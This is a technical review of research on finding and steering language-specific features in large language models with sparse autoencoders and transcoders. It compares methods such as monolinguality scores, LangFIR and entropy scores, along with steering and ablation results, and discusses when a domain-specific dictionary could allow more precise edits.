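Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language-specific features in open autoencoders for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through each model and gave every feature a monolinguality score. For feature $s$ and language $L$, the score is

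$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average activation on $L$ and $\gamma_s^L$ is the mean of its average activations on the other languages.

Feature 13788 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has an average activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean, 1.98 on Thai and close to zero on the other six languages. Subtracting the mean over the nine languages other than Chinese, about 1.10, gives the feature a score of about 15.4 for Chinese. For most languages, one feature scored far higher than the rest.

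A feature can have a high score and still be active on other languages. Feature 13788 is active on Japanese at over a quarter of its Chinese level, perhaps because the two languages share many characters. A feature with an average activation of 20 on Chinese and 4.6 on every other language would get the same score. The score also favours features that are active on most tokens. If a feature for a Mandarin classifier had an activation of 50 on 1% of Chinese tokens and zero elsewhere, its score would be only 0.5. The method is therefore suited to finding features for language identity and would probably miss features for a concept that belongs to one language.

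Deng and colleagues also tested whether the features respond only to the spelling of individual words. They had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish sentence, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish features more strongly than it did on its own, and activated its own language's features less. The effect was larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The features therefore depend partly on context, which makes it less likely that they merely detect scripts or familiar words, though the evidence is limited because each language had only five sentences.

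Finding features this way requires text in several languages. Wong and colleagues avoid this with LangFIR, which compares text in one language with random token sequences. They reason that many features active on German text respond to properties of any text, such as punctuation and spacing, and should also be active on the random sequences.

LangFIR takes about 100 sentences in the target language and generates a random sequence of similar length for each. It averages the residual-stream vectors over each sequence and passes the result through the autoencoder's encoder. Let $\rho_j^{\text{lang}}$ be the share of sentences on which feature $j$ is active, and $\rho_j^{\text{rand}}$ the share of random sequences. With a threshold $\tau$, the method keeps

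$$S_{\text{spec}} = \{j : \rho_j^{\text{lang}} \ge \tau\} \setminus \{j : \rho_j^{\text{rand}} \ge \tau\}.$$

The default threshold is 1. A feature active on all 100 German sentences and 40 of the 100 random sequences is kept, but one active on all the sentences and all the sequences is removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, this filter removed nearly all the candidates, typically leaving fewer than five features per language.

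The filter does not compare the target language with others, so a feature that German shares with Dutch could pass. Wong and colleagues checked the top features on English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, and found that each was strongly active only on its own language. But no two of these languages are as close as German and Dutch or Spanish and Portuguese. The default threshold also excludes any feature that is inactive on even one of the 100 sentences, so LangFIR, too, is unlikely to find features for particular constructions.

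A method that works for German may not work for English, which had fewer features than the other languages and a top feature that was barely active. Wong and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English may represent general concepts in a form close to English, which would make it hard for an autoencoder to separate English from those concepts. The filter could also be responsible. A tokenizer's vocabulary usually contains many English words and word fragments, so random sequences may activate English features, which the filter would discard.

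### Removing a language

Both studies tested their features by ablation. They projected the directions of a language's top two features out of the residual stream, one layer at a time, and measured the change in cross-entropy loss, the model's prediction error on text. The loss rose substantially on the target language and much less on others. In the LangFIR experiments, English was again the exception, with almost no change in most layers.

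Deng and colleagues found that closely related languages are harder to separate. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and removing the French features noticeably increased the loss on Spanish. The loss on Japanese hardly changed in any layer. A test that measured side effects only on distant languages would have missed the effect on Spanish.

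In some layers, removing both French features increased the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because each can partly substitute for the other. The same may be true of the addition features in Llama 3.1 8B.

An increase in loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model can no longer process French. It may still process the text correctly but predict that the next word will be in another language, which would also raise the loss. Asking it to answer questions in English about a French text could help separate these explanations. Both studies compared the effects of ablating features across languages, but neither compared them with the effects of removing a difference-in-means direction. Their results show that the features are selective, but not that ablating them is more selective than using the simpler method.

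### Producing another language

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed a single autoencoder feature at one layer to make a model write in a particular language. They used 1,000 pairs of translated sentences to find the features whose average activation differed most between English and the target language (Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French). They then added this difference to the feature's activation while the model continued English prompts such as "Artificial intelligence is important because". At each layer, they tried three features and reported the best result.

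Steering worked best in the middle to late layers. In Gemma 2 9B, fastText identified 85% to 98% of the outputs as the target language. Chou and colleagues compared this with an instruction-tuned version of the model prompted with "Please generate in" followed by the language's name.

They also measured how close each output's meaning was to the prompt, using LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from different languages as comparable vectors. They counted outputs in the wrong language as zero similarity, which lowers the average for a method that often misses the target language. Dividing the average similarity by the share of outputs in the correct language estimates the similarity for those outputs alone, assuming both figures come from the same set of outputs.

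| Target | Correct language, steered | Correct language, prompted | Similarity when correct, steered | Similarity when correct, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.46 | 0.76 |

Steering produced the requested language more often than prompting did, but among outputs in the correct language, the prompted ones were closer in meaning to the prompt. A model that only translated the prompt would score very highly on this measure, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better continuation. The instruction used for prompting was vague, so a clearer one might have produced the right language more often.

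Chou and colleagues then examined which components produce the language signal. At layers 23 and 29 of Gemma 2 9B, the attention output of the same layer contributed most to the direction of the Chinese feature. At layer 29, one attention head stood out for all four languages. This could be a problem for MLP transcoders, because editing their features leaves the attention output in place.

Deng and colleagues instead used autoencoder features to choose where to steer. To move a text from French to Japanese, they added an ordinary difference-in-means vector, computed from raw activations, only at tokens where the top two French features were active. Because this method relies on features for the language already present, it avoids the problem that a feature for the target language may be inactive.

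They compared this gated method, applied at three consecutive layers, with an ungated vector at one layer. Across nine languages and three models, the gated version had both a higher success rate and a lower loss on text in other languages in 20 of the 27 cases. For Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, success rose from 85.7% to 97.0%, and the loss on other languages fell from 3.7 to 3.0. For Thai, the loss also fell, but so did success, from 88.4% to 78.0%. Restricting where a vector acts can therefore reduce side effects without changing its direction.

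LangFIR builds its steering vector by multiplying each selected feature's decoder vector by the feature's average activation on the target language, adding the results and scaling the sum to length one. A single feature already worked well. Wong and colleagues tested the method on translations from English into 12 languages, with a prompt that didn't name the target language. The table shows language accuracy multiplied by BLEU, averaged over languages and three datasets, where BLEU is calculated only on outputs in the correct language.

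| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Best earlier method using one language | 3.3 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| Autoencoder version of difference-in-means | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| Difference-in-means | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |

LangFIR had the highest average on every model, but it beat the best alternative by only 0.2, 2.7 and 0.7 points. Wong and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 4.7 times, but only over the best earlier method that needs text in just one language, and on Gemma 3 1B. LangFIR's clearest advantage over difference-in-means is that it needs no translated sentences. It performed about as well with only ten sentences in the target language.

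The averages also don't show how much the scores vary between languages. On Llama 3.1 8B, LangFIR scored 2.7 for Dutch and 4.5 for Vietnamese, compared with 23.7 and 19.7 for difference-in-means. On Gemma 3 1B, however, LangFIR scored 17.8 for Dutch, compared with 3.8 for difference-in-means. Wong and colleagues attribute LangFIR's weak results to the quality of the autoencoders and to settings they tuned on only four languages. Because each score is the product of language accuracy and BLEU, the scores can't show which method is more precise.

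### What steering does to the task

A steered model may write in the right language but do the task worse. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting, steering with a single autoencoder feature, and an earlier method that changes language-specific neurons. The study scored each feature by its median activation across the tokens of a sentence, so only features active on about half the tokens or more could rank highly.

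In the first test, the models translated English sentences into German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. The prompt named the target language only in the prompting condition. The table shows averages over the five languages.

| Model | Prompting: accuracy, BLEU | Neurons: accuracy, BLEU | Autoencoder feature: accuracy, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98%, 30.9 | 5%, 0.9 | 96%, 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97%, 34.8 | 25%, 5.4 | 91%, 11.7 |
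| Llama 3.1 8B | 95%, 30.7 | 45%, 11.2 | 91%, 14.8 |

The autoencoder features controlled the output language far better than neurons did and almost as well as prompting, but their BLEU scores were less than half those for prompting. The results also somewhat favour steering, because Zwirner and colleagues chose the best feature for each language by its combined accuracy and BLEU on this same task.

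They attribute the low BLEU scores mainly to text that the steered models added after a correct translation. One Spanish translation, for instance, ends in a long string of repeated twos. But their examples also contain translation errors. A German one follows English word order, beginning "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler" where German would have "Am Montag" followed directly by the verb. One Chinese example is garbled and leaves out the word for "crashed". Judging the translation separately from the text after it would show how much steering damages each.

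The second test used questions and passages in English and required answers in German, Spanish or Chinese. Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions per language, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Target | Method | Answers in target language | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of answers in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Steering | 38% | 27% | 71% |
| German | Prompting | 36% | 27% | 75% |
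| German | Both | 84% | 60% | 71% |
| Spanish | Steering | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Spanish | Prompting | 29% | 18% | 62% |
| Spanish | Both | 95% | 64% | 67% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% | 58% |
| Chinese | Prompting | 20% | 13% | 65% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% | 57% |

Prompting, which had worked almost perfectly for translation, often failed here. The request for the target language came at the end of a long English prompt, and this version of Llama had no instruction tuning. Combining prompting with steering gave the most correct answers in every language. Zwirner and colleagues suggest that steering may strengthen an instruction the model has already received rather than cause the language switch on its own.

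The last column comes closest to measuring side effects. Steered answers were correct 4 to 7 percentage points less often than prompted ones. But the prompted figure for Chinese is based on only 20 answers, and the methods succeeded on different questions, so these gaps could be due to chance or to differences in difficulty.

### The wider dispute over autoencoder steering

Outside language control, a 2025 benchmark weakened the case for steering with autoencoders. AxBench, introduced by Wu and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept, such as baseball, while following an unrelated instruction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperformed autoencoders, and that prompting was much more effective than the other methods.

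In AxBench, a language model rates each output from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} + 1} = 1.5,$$

and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This penalises an intervention that inserts the concept but ruins the text. It doesn't reveal whether the intervention also changed other concepts, so a high score isn't proof of precision.

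Jørgensen and Hansen argue that part of the problem was poor labelling. Wu and colleagues had relied on existing feature descriptions written by language models, and a wrong description means steering the wrong concept. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They matched each feature with the tag that best fitted its activations, required some evidence that the feature affected the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

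With these labels, autoencoder steering in Gemma 2 performed almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights, but not as well as prompting. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, so they tested concepts for which the autoencoder had a suitable feature. A researcher interested in one particular concept may not find such a feature.

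Labelling is less of a problem for language identity, because the studies of language features already used text in a known language to select the features. For a concept within one language, such as a Mandarin classifier or a C++ template, researchers would first have to build a set of labelled examples. They could use the same examples to compute a difference-in-means vector, so a sparse feature would have to outperform that vector to justify training the dictionary.

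## Language features found and changed with transcoders

An edit can change a model's output language without changing the meaning of its answer only if the model represents language and meaning at least partly separately. Several studies have used transcoders to test whether models do this.

### One question in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller production models. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and ended each prompt with an opening quotation mark.

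The attribution graphs divide the computation into an operation (finding an antonym), the word it applies to ("small") and the language of the answer. Of the 27 features grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning, so the languages shared fewer influential features than active ones. Other features tracked the language, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French text.

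Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately in the original model. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. When they replaced the early-layer features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language, the model gave an answer with the same meaning in that other language.

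That is what a precise language edit should do, but the evidence comes from one kind of prompt. Some of the edits also pushed features far outside their normal range. Editing the synonym features, for example, began to work at about four times their usual activation, and the experiment used six times. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their examples as successes. They didn't compare the language edit with an ordinary steering vector.

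They also found that English works as a default. The multilingual features for "large" promote the English word more strongly than its translations, while output in other languages depends more on features specific to one word in one language. Switching an answer from French to English may therefore be easier than the reverse.

To test how widely languages share features, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese and compared the active features layer by layer. They divided the number of features active on both versions of a paragraph by the number active on either. If 300 features are active on the English text, 200 on the French and 100 on both, the overlap is $100/400 = 0.25$. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different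 scripts. If overlap keeps growing with model size, editing a concept in the middle layers of a large model will usually change it in every language.

### Models trained on five languages

Claude's training data isn't public, so it's hard to know how much its features reflect the share of English in that data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues avoid this problem by training models from scratch in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (first released November 2025, revised February 2026).

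The study covers English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four of its models use the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web pages. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. A fifth model of this size was trained without English. Four smaller models, with four layers each, were trained on translated children's stories in the same proportions. Harrasse and colleagues also examined Llama 3.2 1B.

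The cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) were trained on equal amounts of activation data from each language so that they wouldn't favour the dominant one. For the GPT-2-style models, each CLT has 24,576 features per layer, and its decoders alone have about 1.47 billion parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model. Training used about 200 million tokens in passages of only 16 tokens. It stopped once the CLT was sparse enough and explained more than 70% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so a substantial part of the output could remain in the reconstruction error. Because of memory limits, the CLT for Llama had far fewer features relative to its model's size.

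### The entropy score

Harrasse and colleagues measure how evenly a feature's activity is spread across the five languages. They count a feature as active in a passage if it fires on at least one token. If $A_l$ is the number of passages in language $l$ where the feature is active, its share for that language is

$$p_l = \frac{A_l}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}},$$

and the score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

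$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l.$$

Suppose that 90% of the passages where a feature is active are German, and the other four languages account for 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The five terms $-p_l \ln p_l$ are about $0.095$, $0.129$, $0.105$, $0.078$ and $0.046$, which sum to $0.453$. Dividing by $\ln 5 \approx 1.609$ gives a score of about $0.28$. If each language accounts for 20%, the sum is $\ln 5$ and the score is 1. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0.

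Unlike a score that compares average activations, this one doesn't penalise rare features. A feature for one Mandarin classifier would score 0 even if it were active in just 1% of Chinese passages. But a feature for the Chinese word for "tea" would also score 0, although the concept of tea isn't specific to Chinese.

The score can also mislead when two languages share a feature. A feature split equally between French and German scores $\ln 2 / \ln 5 \approx 0.43$. A feature with 80% of its passages in German and 5% in each of the other languages scores about $0.48$, so it appears less language-specific than the shared feature. A researcher choosing a feature for editing German needs the five shares as well as the score. The score also ignores activation strength, so a weak activation on one token adds as much to it as a strong activation on all 16.

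### Where the language-specific features are

In the 12-layer models, the average score, weighted by how often each feature was active, was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the output. This is an inverted U, though Harrasse and colleagues call it "U-shaped". The pattern appeared with every proportion of English in the training data and in Llama 3.2 1B, but not in the four-layer models. The model trained without English also had it, peaking at layers 5 to 6, so languages can share the middle layers without English as an intermediate language.

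The early and late layers score low for partly different reasons. Many early features respond to a single token, especially in the first layer, and most tokens belong mainly to one language. In the late layers, a few features come closest to representing the language of the text itself. They are active on 50–100% of the tokens in their language and are inactive mostly at the beginning of a passage, where the first few letters or words could still be English, French or German.

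Harrasse and colleagues label a feature language-specific if it is active on at least 3% of all tokens and at least half of the passages where it fires are in one language. With five equally represented languages, a feature active only on German would need to fire on at least 15% of German tokens. The rule therefore favours features for language identity, as do most of the earlier selection rules.

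An appendix reports that the language-specific features of different languages overlap by 77% to 89%. These figures don't fit the definition, under which a feature can belong to two languages only if exactly half of its passages come from each. That should almost never happen, so the overlap must come from some other calculation. The figures therefore aren't good evidence that an edit to German, for example, would affect English through shared features.

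In the attribution graphs, the models used groups of multilingual features in the middle layers to predict content words, such as "seasons" after a list of the four seasons. They relied mainly on language-specific features to predict the preposition after "It was a piece" or "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"). A researcher who wants to change how a model uses French prepositions may therefore find features to edit that English doesn't share, though Harrasse and colleagues tested only a few such sentences.

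One Arabic example seems closer to a concept specific to one language. In the model trained on equal proportions of the five languages, some features connected *qalb*, "heart", with an older sense of change or transformation. Harrasse and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model had recovered a relationship from the word's history. A simpler explanation is that *qalb* can also mean "turning over" in Arabic and shares its consonants with related verbs, so the features may respond to spelling.

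Arabic also poses a practical problem because the tokenizer often splits its words into fragments with no meaning of their own, which the first few layers have to reassemble. In the models' graphs, languages with more fragmented words had weaker connections from the input tokens to the features needed for the answer. Someone editing an Arabic word may need to intervene at its last fragment, or at a later layer, where the model has put the word together.

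### Replacing one language with another

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether the late, high-frequency features control the output language. They set the features for the prompt's language to zero and added those for the target language, using their activations on a translation of the prompt. One prompt was "Autumn, Winter, Fall, and Spring are the four", which should end in "seasons" or its French or German equivalent.

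Harrasse and colleagues measured how the correct word in the target language ranked among all the tokens the model could output. The intervention raised that rank substantially, but a higher rank doesn't necessarily change the answer. If the French word moved from 5,000th place to fifth, for instance, the model would still most likely answer in English. The researchers write that a perfect prediction typically required changing additional features or searching over intervention strengths.

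The features that Lindsey and colleagues found for particular words in particular languages suggest one reason. By the late layers, the model may already be promoting the English word "seasons", so a general signal for French has to outweigh it. After an edit in the early layers, like the one in Claude, the rest of the model can still promote a French word instead. But early features may be available only for some prompts. Harrasse and colleagues also found early features for the output language after an opening quotation mark, as in the Claude prompts, but not consistently elsewhere.

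Harrasse and colleagues claim in their conclusion that such interventions can "reliably" shift the output language. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, extends this claim to prompts in any language. The published results don't support either claim. Harrasse and colleagues report no success rate over a set of prompts, and they don't measure fluency, translation quality or effects on a third language. Their experiments show that the late features influence the output language, but not how precisely they can control it.

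They also used feature groups to correct answers within a language. Asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English failed to answer "women". The graph lacked a group of features for men and women that was present in most other languages. Harrasse and colleagues added the group's decoder vectors to the residual stream,

$$v = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i,$$

and the model gave the correct answer. In these experiments, they searched for a value of $\alpha$ between 1 and 30, and between −30 and −1 for features that copy a word from the prompt. They chose the strengths for their effect on the answer, so the corrections say little about side effects.

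This vector isn't specific to Arabic, because the other languages use the same features. Someone could correct the answer in Arabic alone by adding the vector only on tokens where an Arabic language feature is active. Deng, Wan and colleagues limited side effects in a similar way with autoencoder features, but Harrasse and colleagues didn't try this method.

Harrasse and colleagues also compared each model before and after extra training on Arabic, Chinese or German. They continued training the CLT on the new activations and looked for features whose vectors had changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, and in the last layer the most altered features promoted words in the language of the extra training. This supports the idea that late features handle language-specific output. Extra training on German also increased the share of Arabic features among those that changed most, which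 suggests that languages aren't fully separate. Some of these changes may come from the additional training of the CLT itself. Continuing to train the CLT on the unchanged model would show how much.

### Language switching with open Gemma transcoders

The least encouraging evidence comes from *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, June 2025), by a different group from Deng, Wan and colleagues. Deng, Hu and colleagues worked mainly with autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their activations across the tokens of a prompt was above 0.9, and each connected set of linked features formed a component.

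They tested this on translations of 11 English words into French, German and Spanish. To change the target language, they ablated the component for the requested language and amplified the component for another. For example, a request for the French word for "love" then produced the Spanish *amor*. This worked in 98% of cases, averaged over the languages. An answer counted only if it was the right word in the new language, so the score also measures whether the meaning stayed the same.

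In an appendix, Deng, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open transcoders for the same model, and the success rate was 27%. They tried whole-number steering strengths up to 20 and kept the one that worked best, so even this figure may be optimistic. Ablation was also often ineffective. They found components that affected the output for only 7 of the 11 words. For some prompts, ablating nearly all of the most active features didn't change the answer, though they don't report how many prompts.

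Their explanation is that some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error, which ablation leaves in place. In the autoencoder experiment, they removed the error by replacing the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoders also covered any language signal from attention, which the transcoders would have missed.

The components differed too. Deng, Hu and colleagues had to lower the correlation threshold to 0.7 for the transcoders, which produced very large components that overlapped between languages. They then used only the features unique to each language. The gap between 98% and 27% therefore reflects several differences in method and doesn't show that transcoder features are worse in general.

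The experiments also differ in how often the edited features are active. In the autoencoder experiment, Deng, Hu and colleagues discarded all features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. This filter would exclude the high-frequency features that Harrasse and colleagues edited, so the 98% success rate came from rarer features, which may represent the task of translating into Spanish rather than Spanish text. In preliminary tests, ablating frequent features made the output incoherent. Those tests weren't limited to language features, but they are a reason to check fluency after setting a language's most frequent features to zero.

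Deng, Hu and colleagues measured some side effects of ablating the autoencoder components for translation. The model still answered every question about countries and verb forms correctly, but its accuracy on other translation prompts fell from 100% to 83%, so most of the damage was on tasks close to the target. They don't report this test for the transcoders.

Deng, Hu and colleagues found by inspection that the transcoder components included features that Hanna and colleagues had chosen by hand to demonstrate language interventions with *circuit-tracer*. This library lets users change features on any text without first building an attribution graph, and keep the change active while the model writes several tokens. The overlap between the manual and automatic searches makes it more likely that these features affect the output language. But Deng, Hu and colleagues don't say how many features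 overlapped, and a demonstration on selected examples can't establish how often an intervention works.

### Whether late language features are single neurons

The late language features may be little more than neurons. They are active very often, like the near-copies of neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in late layers, and the "C++" neuron that Sharma and Raman amplified was in the last layer. This is only an inference, because no transcoder study of language compared its features with neurons.

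In translation tests by Zwirner and colleagues, changing language-specific neurons produced the requested language far less often than changing one autoencoder feature. However, the autoencoder features may have combined signals from several layers, and a better choice of neurons might have worked.

A researcher could check directly by comparing each language feature with every neuron in its layer. If $e$ and $d$ are the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, and $w_n^{\text{in}}$ and $w_n^{\text{out}}$ are the input and output vectors of neuron $n$, the best match is

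$$m = \max_n \, \min\!\left(\cos(e, w_n^{\text{in}}),\ \cos(d, w_n^{\text{out}})\right).$$

The smaller of the two similarities is high only if the feature and the neuron both respond to the same input and write the same output. A value above 0.7 would meet the stricter of Shabalin and Piotrowski's thresholds. It would almost never occur by chance, since the cosine between two random directions in the 768-dimensional models of Harrasse and colleagues is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$. In a gated model such as Gemma, the comparison should use the sum and difference of each neuron's two input vectors.

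Comparing transcoder features with neurons is simplest in the last layer, where even a CLT feature has only one decoder vector. In earlier layers, a CLT feature's first decoder vector may match a neuron, but the feature isn't a copy of that neuron if its effect comes mostly from its later decoder vectors.

One candidate is feature 9875 at layer 24 of an open transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. Its automatically generated label on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, is "French language". The transcoders McDougall and colleagues released for Gemma 3 would allow the same test at the layer where Qian and Scherrer located the choice of a particular output language.

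Even if a feature matches a neuron geometrically, editing the feature might still be more precise than editing the neuron. A test could change the neuron only on tokens where the feature is active, adjust the strength until both edits shift the output language equally often, and compare the damage to meaning and to other languages. If the damage were the same, the transcoder would have helped to find the neuron but wouldn't have improved the edit.

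### Applying the method to code

These experiments all concern natural languages, but researchers could apply the same method to programming languages. To calculate the entropy score, they would need the same functions written in, for example, Python, C++, Java, C# and Rust. The individual shares would be especially important because *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* found no neurons specific to Java or C#. A feature shared by just those two languages would score 0.43, like the French–German one.

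Side effects would be easier to measure in code than in translation. If an edit made a model write C++ instead of Python, researchers could compile the new program and run it on the same test cases. Failed tests would reveal damage that checking only the output language would miss. Researchers could also check whether the edit changed the model's answers to requests for Java.

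## Why a transcoder trained on one language or domain might be more precise

Most of the dictionaries described so far were trained on text in which any particular language or construction was rare. Someone who wants to edit C++ templates could instead train a transcoder on C++ alone. A dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training tends to use them for whatever lowers the average error most, so a rare concept may have to share a feature with something else or stay in the reconstruction error. Editing a shared feature changes everything that feature represents. A concept is more likely to get its own feature when it is common in the training corpus.

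### How much a rare feature is worth

Take a feature for some Chinese construction. It is active on a share $q$ of Chinese tokens, and Chinese makes up a share $p$ of the training text. Whenever it is active, it lowers the squared error by $g$ and adds $\lambda z$ to the sparsity penalty. It therefore lowers the average loss by

$$\Delta = p\,q\,(g - \lambda z).$$

With $q = 0.01$, $g = 5$ and $\lambda z = 1$, the gain is $0.04$ per token in a corpus that is entirely Chinese. If Chinese is only 1% of the corpus, the gain falls to $0.0004$ per token.

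However, rarity shrinks the penalty as much as the benefit. Each time the feature is active, it lowers the loss by 5 and adds a penalty of 1, so $\Delta$ is positive in both corpora. A dictionary with unlimited width and unlimited training would learn the feature from either corpus. Much the same holds for TopK transcoders, which have no penalty. On a Chinese token, a feature competes for the $k$ places with whatever other features are useful there, regardless of how common Chinese is.

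A feature's rarity matters when the dictionary's width is limited. Suppose there is room for only one more feature, either the Chinese feature or an English feature that is active on one token in 1,000 of the general corpus, with a net gain of 1 each time. The English feature's average gain is $0.001$, more than the Chinese feature's $0.0004$, so it would get the slot. In the Chinese corpus, the English feature gains almost nothing, so the Chinese feature would have a much larger average gain and get the slot instead.

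In a short training run, a rare feature also gets few updates from the main loss, which adjusts a feature's vectors only on tokens where the feature is active. The table shows how many tokens would activate the Chinese feature in runs as long as those of Dunefsky and colleagues (60 million tokens) and Paulo and colleagues (8 billion).

| Training text | Frequency of the construction | In 60 million tokens | In 8 billion tokens |
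|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1% Chinese | 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 800,000 |
| Five languages in equal parts | 1 in 500 | 120,000 | 16 million |
| Chinese only | 1 in 100 | 600,000 | 80 million |

With 800,000 examples, a shortage of updates is an unlikely reason for the feature to be missing. A shortage is more plausible for a single classifier that appears once in 10,000 Chinese tokens, which would have 8,000 examples in the longer general run and 60 in the shorter one.

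*Domain-specific SAEs*, a write-up of experiments on autoencoders, quotes a rough rule from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*: a concept found once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary with about a billion active features. If the rule scales down in proportion, a dictionary with 131,072 features would cover concepts as rare as about one token in 131,072. In the general corpus, that corresponds to about one Chinese token in 1,300, so the dictionary would cover the construction in the table but not the rare classifier. A Chinese-only dictionary of the same width would cover both. If the capacity argument is right, narrow training should therefore help most with concepts that are too rare for the general dictionary but common enough for the Chinese-only one, and do little for anything as frequent as a language's word order.

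It is less clear whether width is the bottleneck. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite an example from Anthropic's work that suggests it is, in which very large autoencoders had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. However, when Shabalin and Piotrowski made a TopK transcoder about thirty times wider, the number of features that reappeared in a second run only slightly more than doubled. Earlier work by Leask and colleagues found that some of the extra features in a larger autoencoder capture new information, while others only refine existing features. Narrow training also frees capacity, but the freed features may not represent the concept an editor wants.

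### Missing from the dictionary, or merged

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, call the failure to capture domain-specific concepts "feature blindness". Their autoencoder for the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on educational web pages, explained 71.9% of the variance on general text but only 45.5% on Russian. That fits the argument well, but an open autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no gap, at 67.2% and 65.7%, so the fit isn't always worse for a language that seems underrepresented in training. These figures also don't show why a dictionary fits Russian badly. It could lack Russian grammatical concepts or handle Cyrillic word fragments poorly.

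Merging is harder to observe, but a small example shows why it would happen. Suppose an MLP layer writes the direction $u_1 = (1, 0)$ for C++ templates and $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for Java generics. The two are equally common, never occur together, and share one dictionary feature. A feature along $u_1$ would remove all of the squared error on templates and at most 36% on generics. A feature halfway between the two directions would remove 80% on each, a higher average. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, training would therefore move the feature to the halfway direction.

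Now someone ablates this feature on a template of strength 2, where the layer's output is $(2, 0)$. The feature's activation is about $1.79$ and its direction about $(0.89, 0.45)$, so the edit subtracts $(1.6, 0.8)$ and leaves

$$(2, 0) - (1.6, 0.8) = (0.4, -0.8) = u_1 - u_2.$$

Half of the template signal remains, and the edit has introduced a negative generics signal. Strengthening the feature would be no better, since it would add the template and generics signals equally.

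In a corpus with no Java, the best single direction is $u_1$. If the corpus included Java but templates were ten times as common as generics, the best single direction would still have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with $u_1$. This suggests that an editor needs the target to be much more common than its close neighbours, which a weighted mixture can achieve without discarding the other data.

The closest published argument concerns autoencoders trained only on English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that in these autoencoders, low-frequency language-specific features are "weakly represented or collapse entirely", so a vector meant for one language may also activate features tied to English. The paper supports this by comparing how well steering works with different autoencoders. Better steering is consistent with fewer concepts being merged into one feature, but it doesn't directly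 show that any two concepts had been merged.

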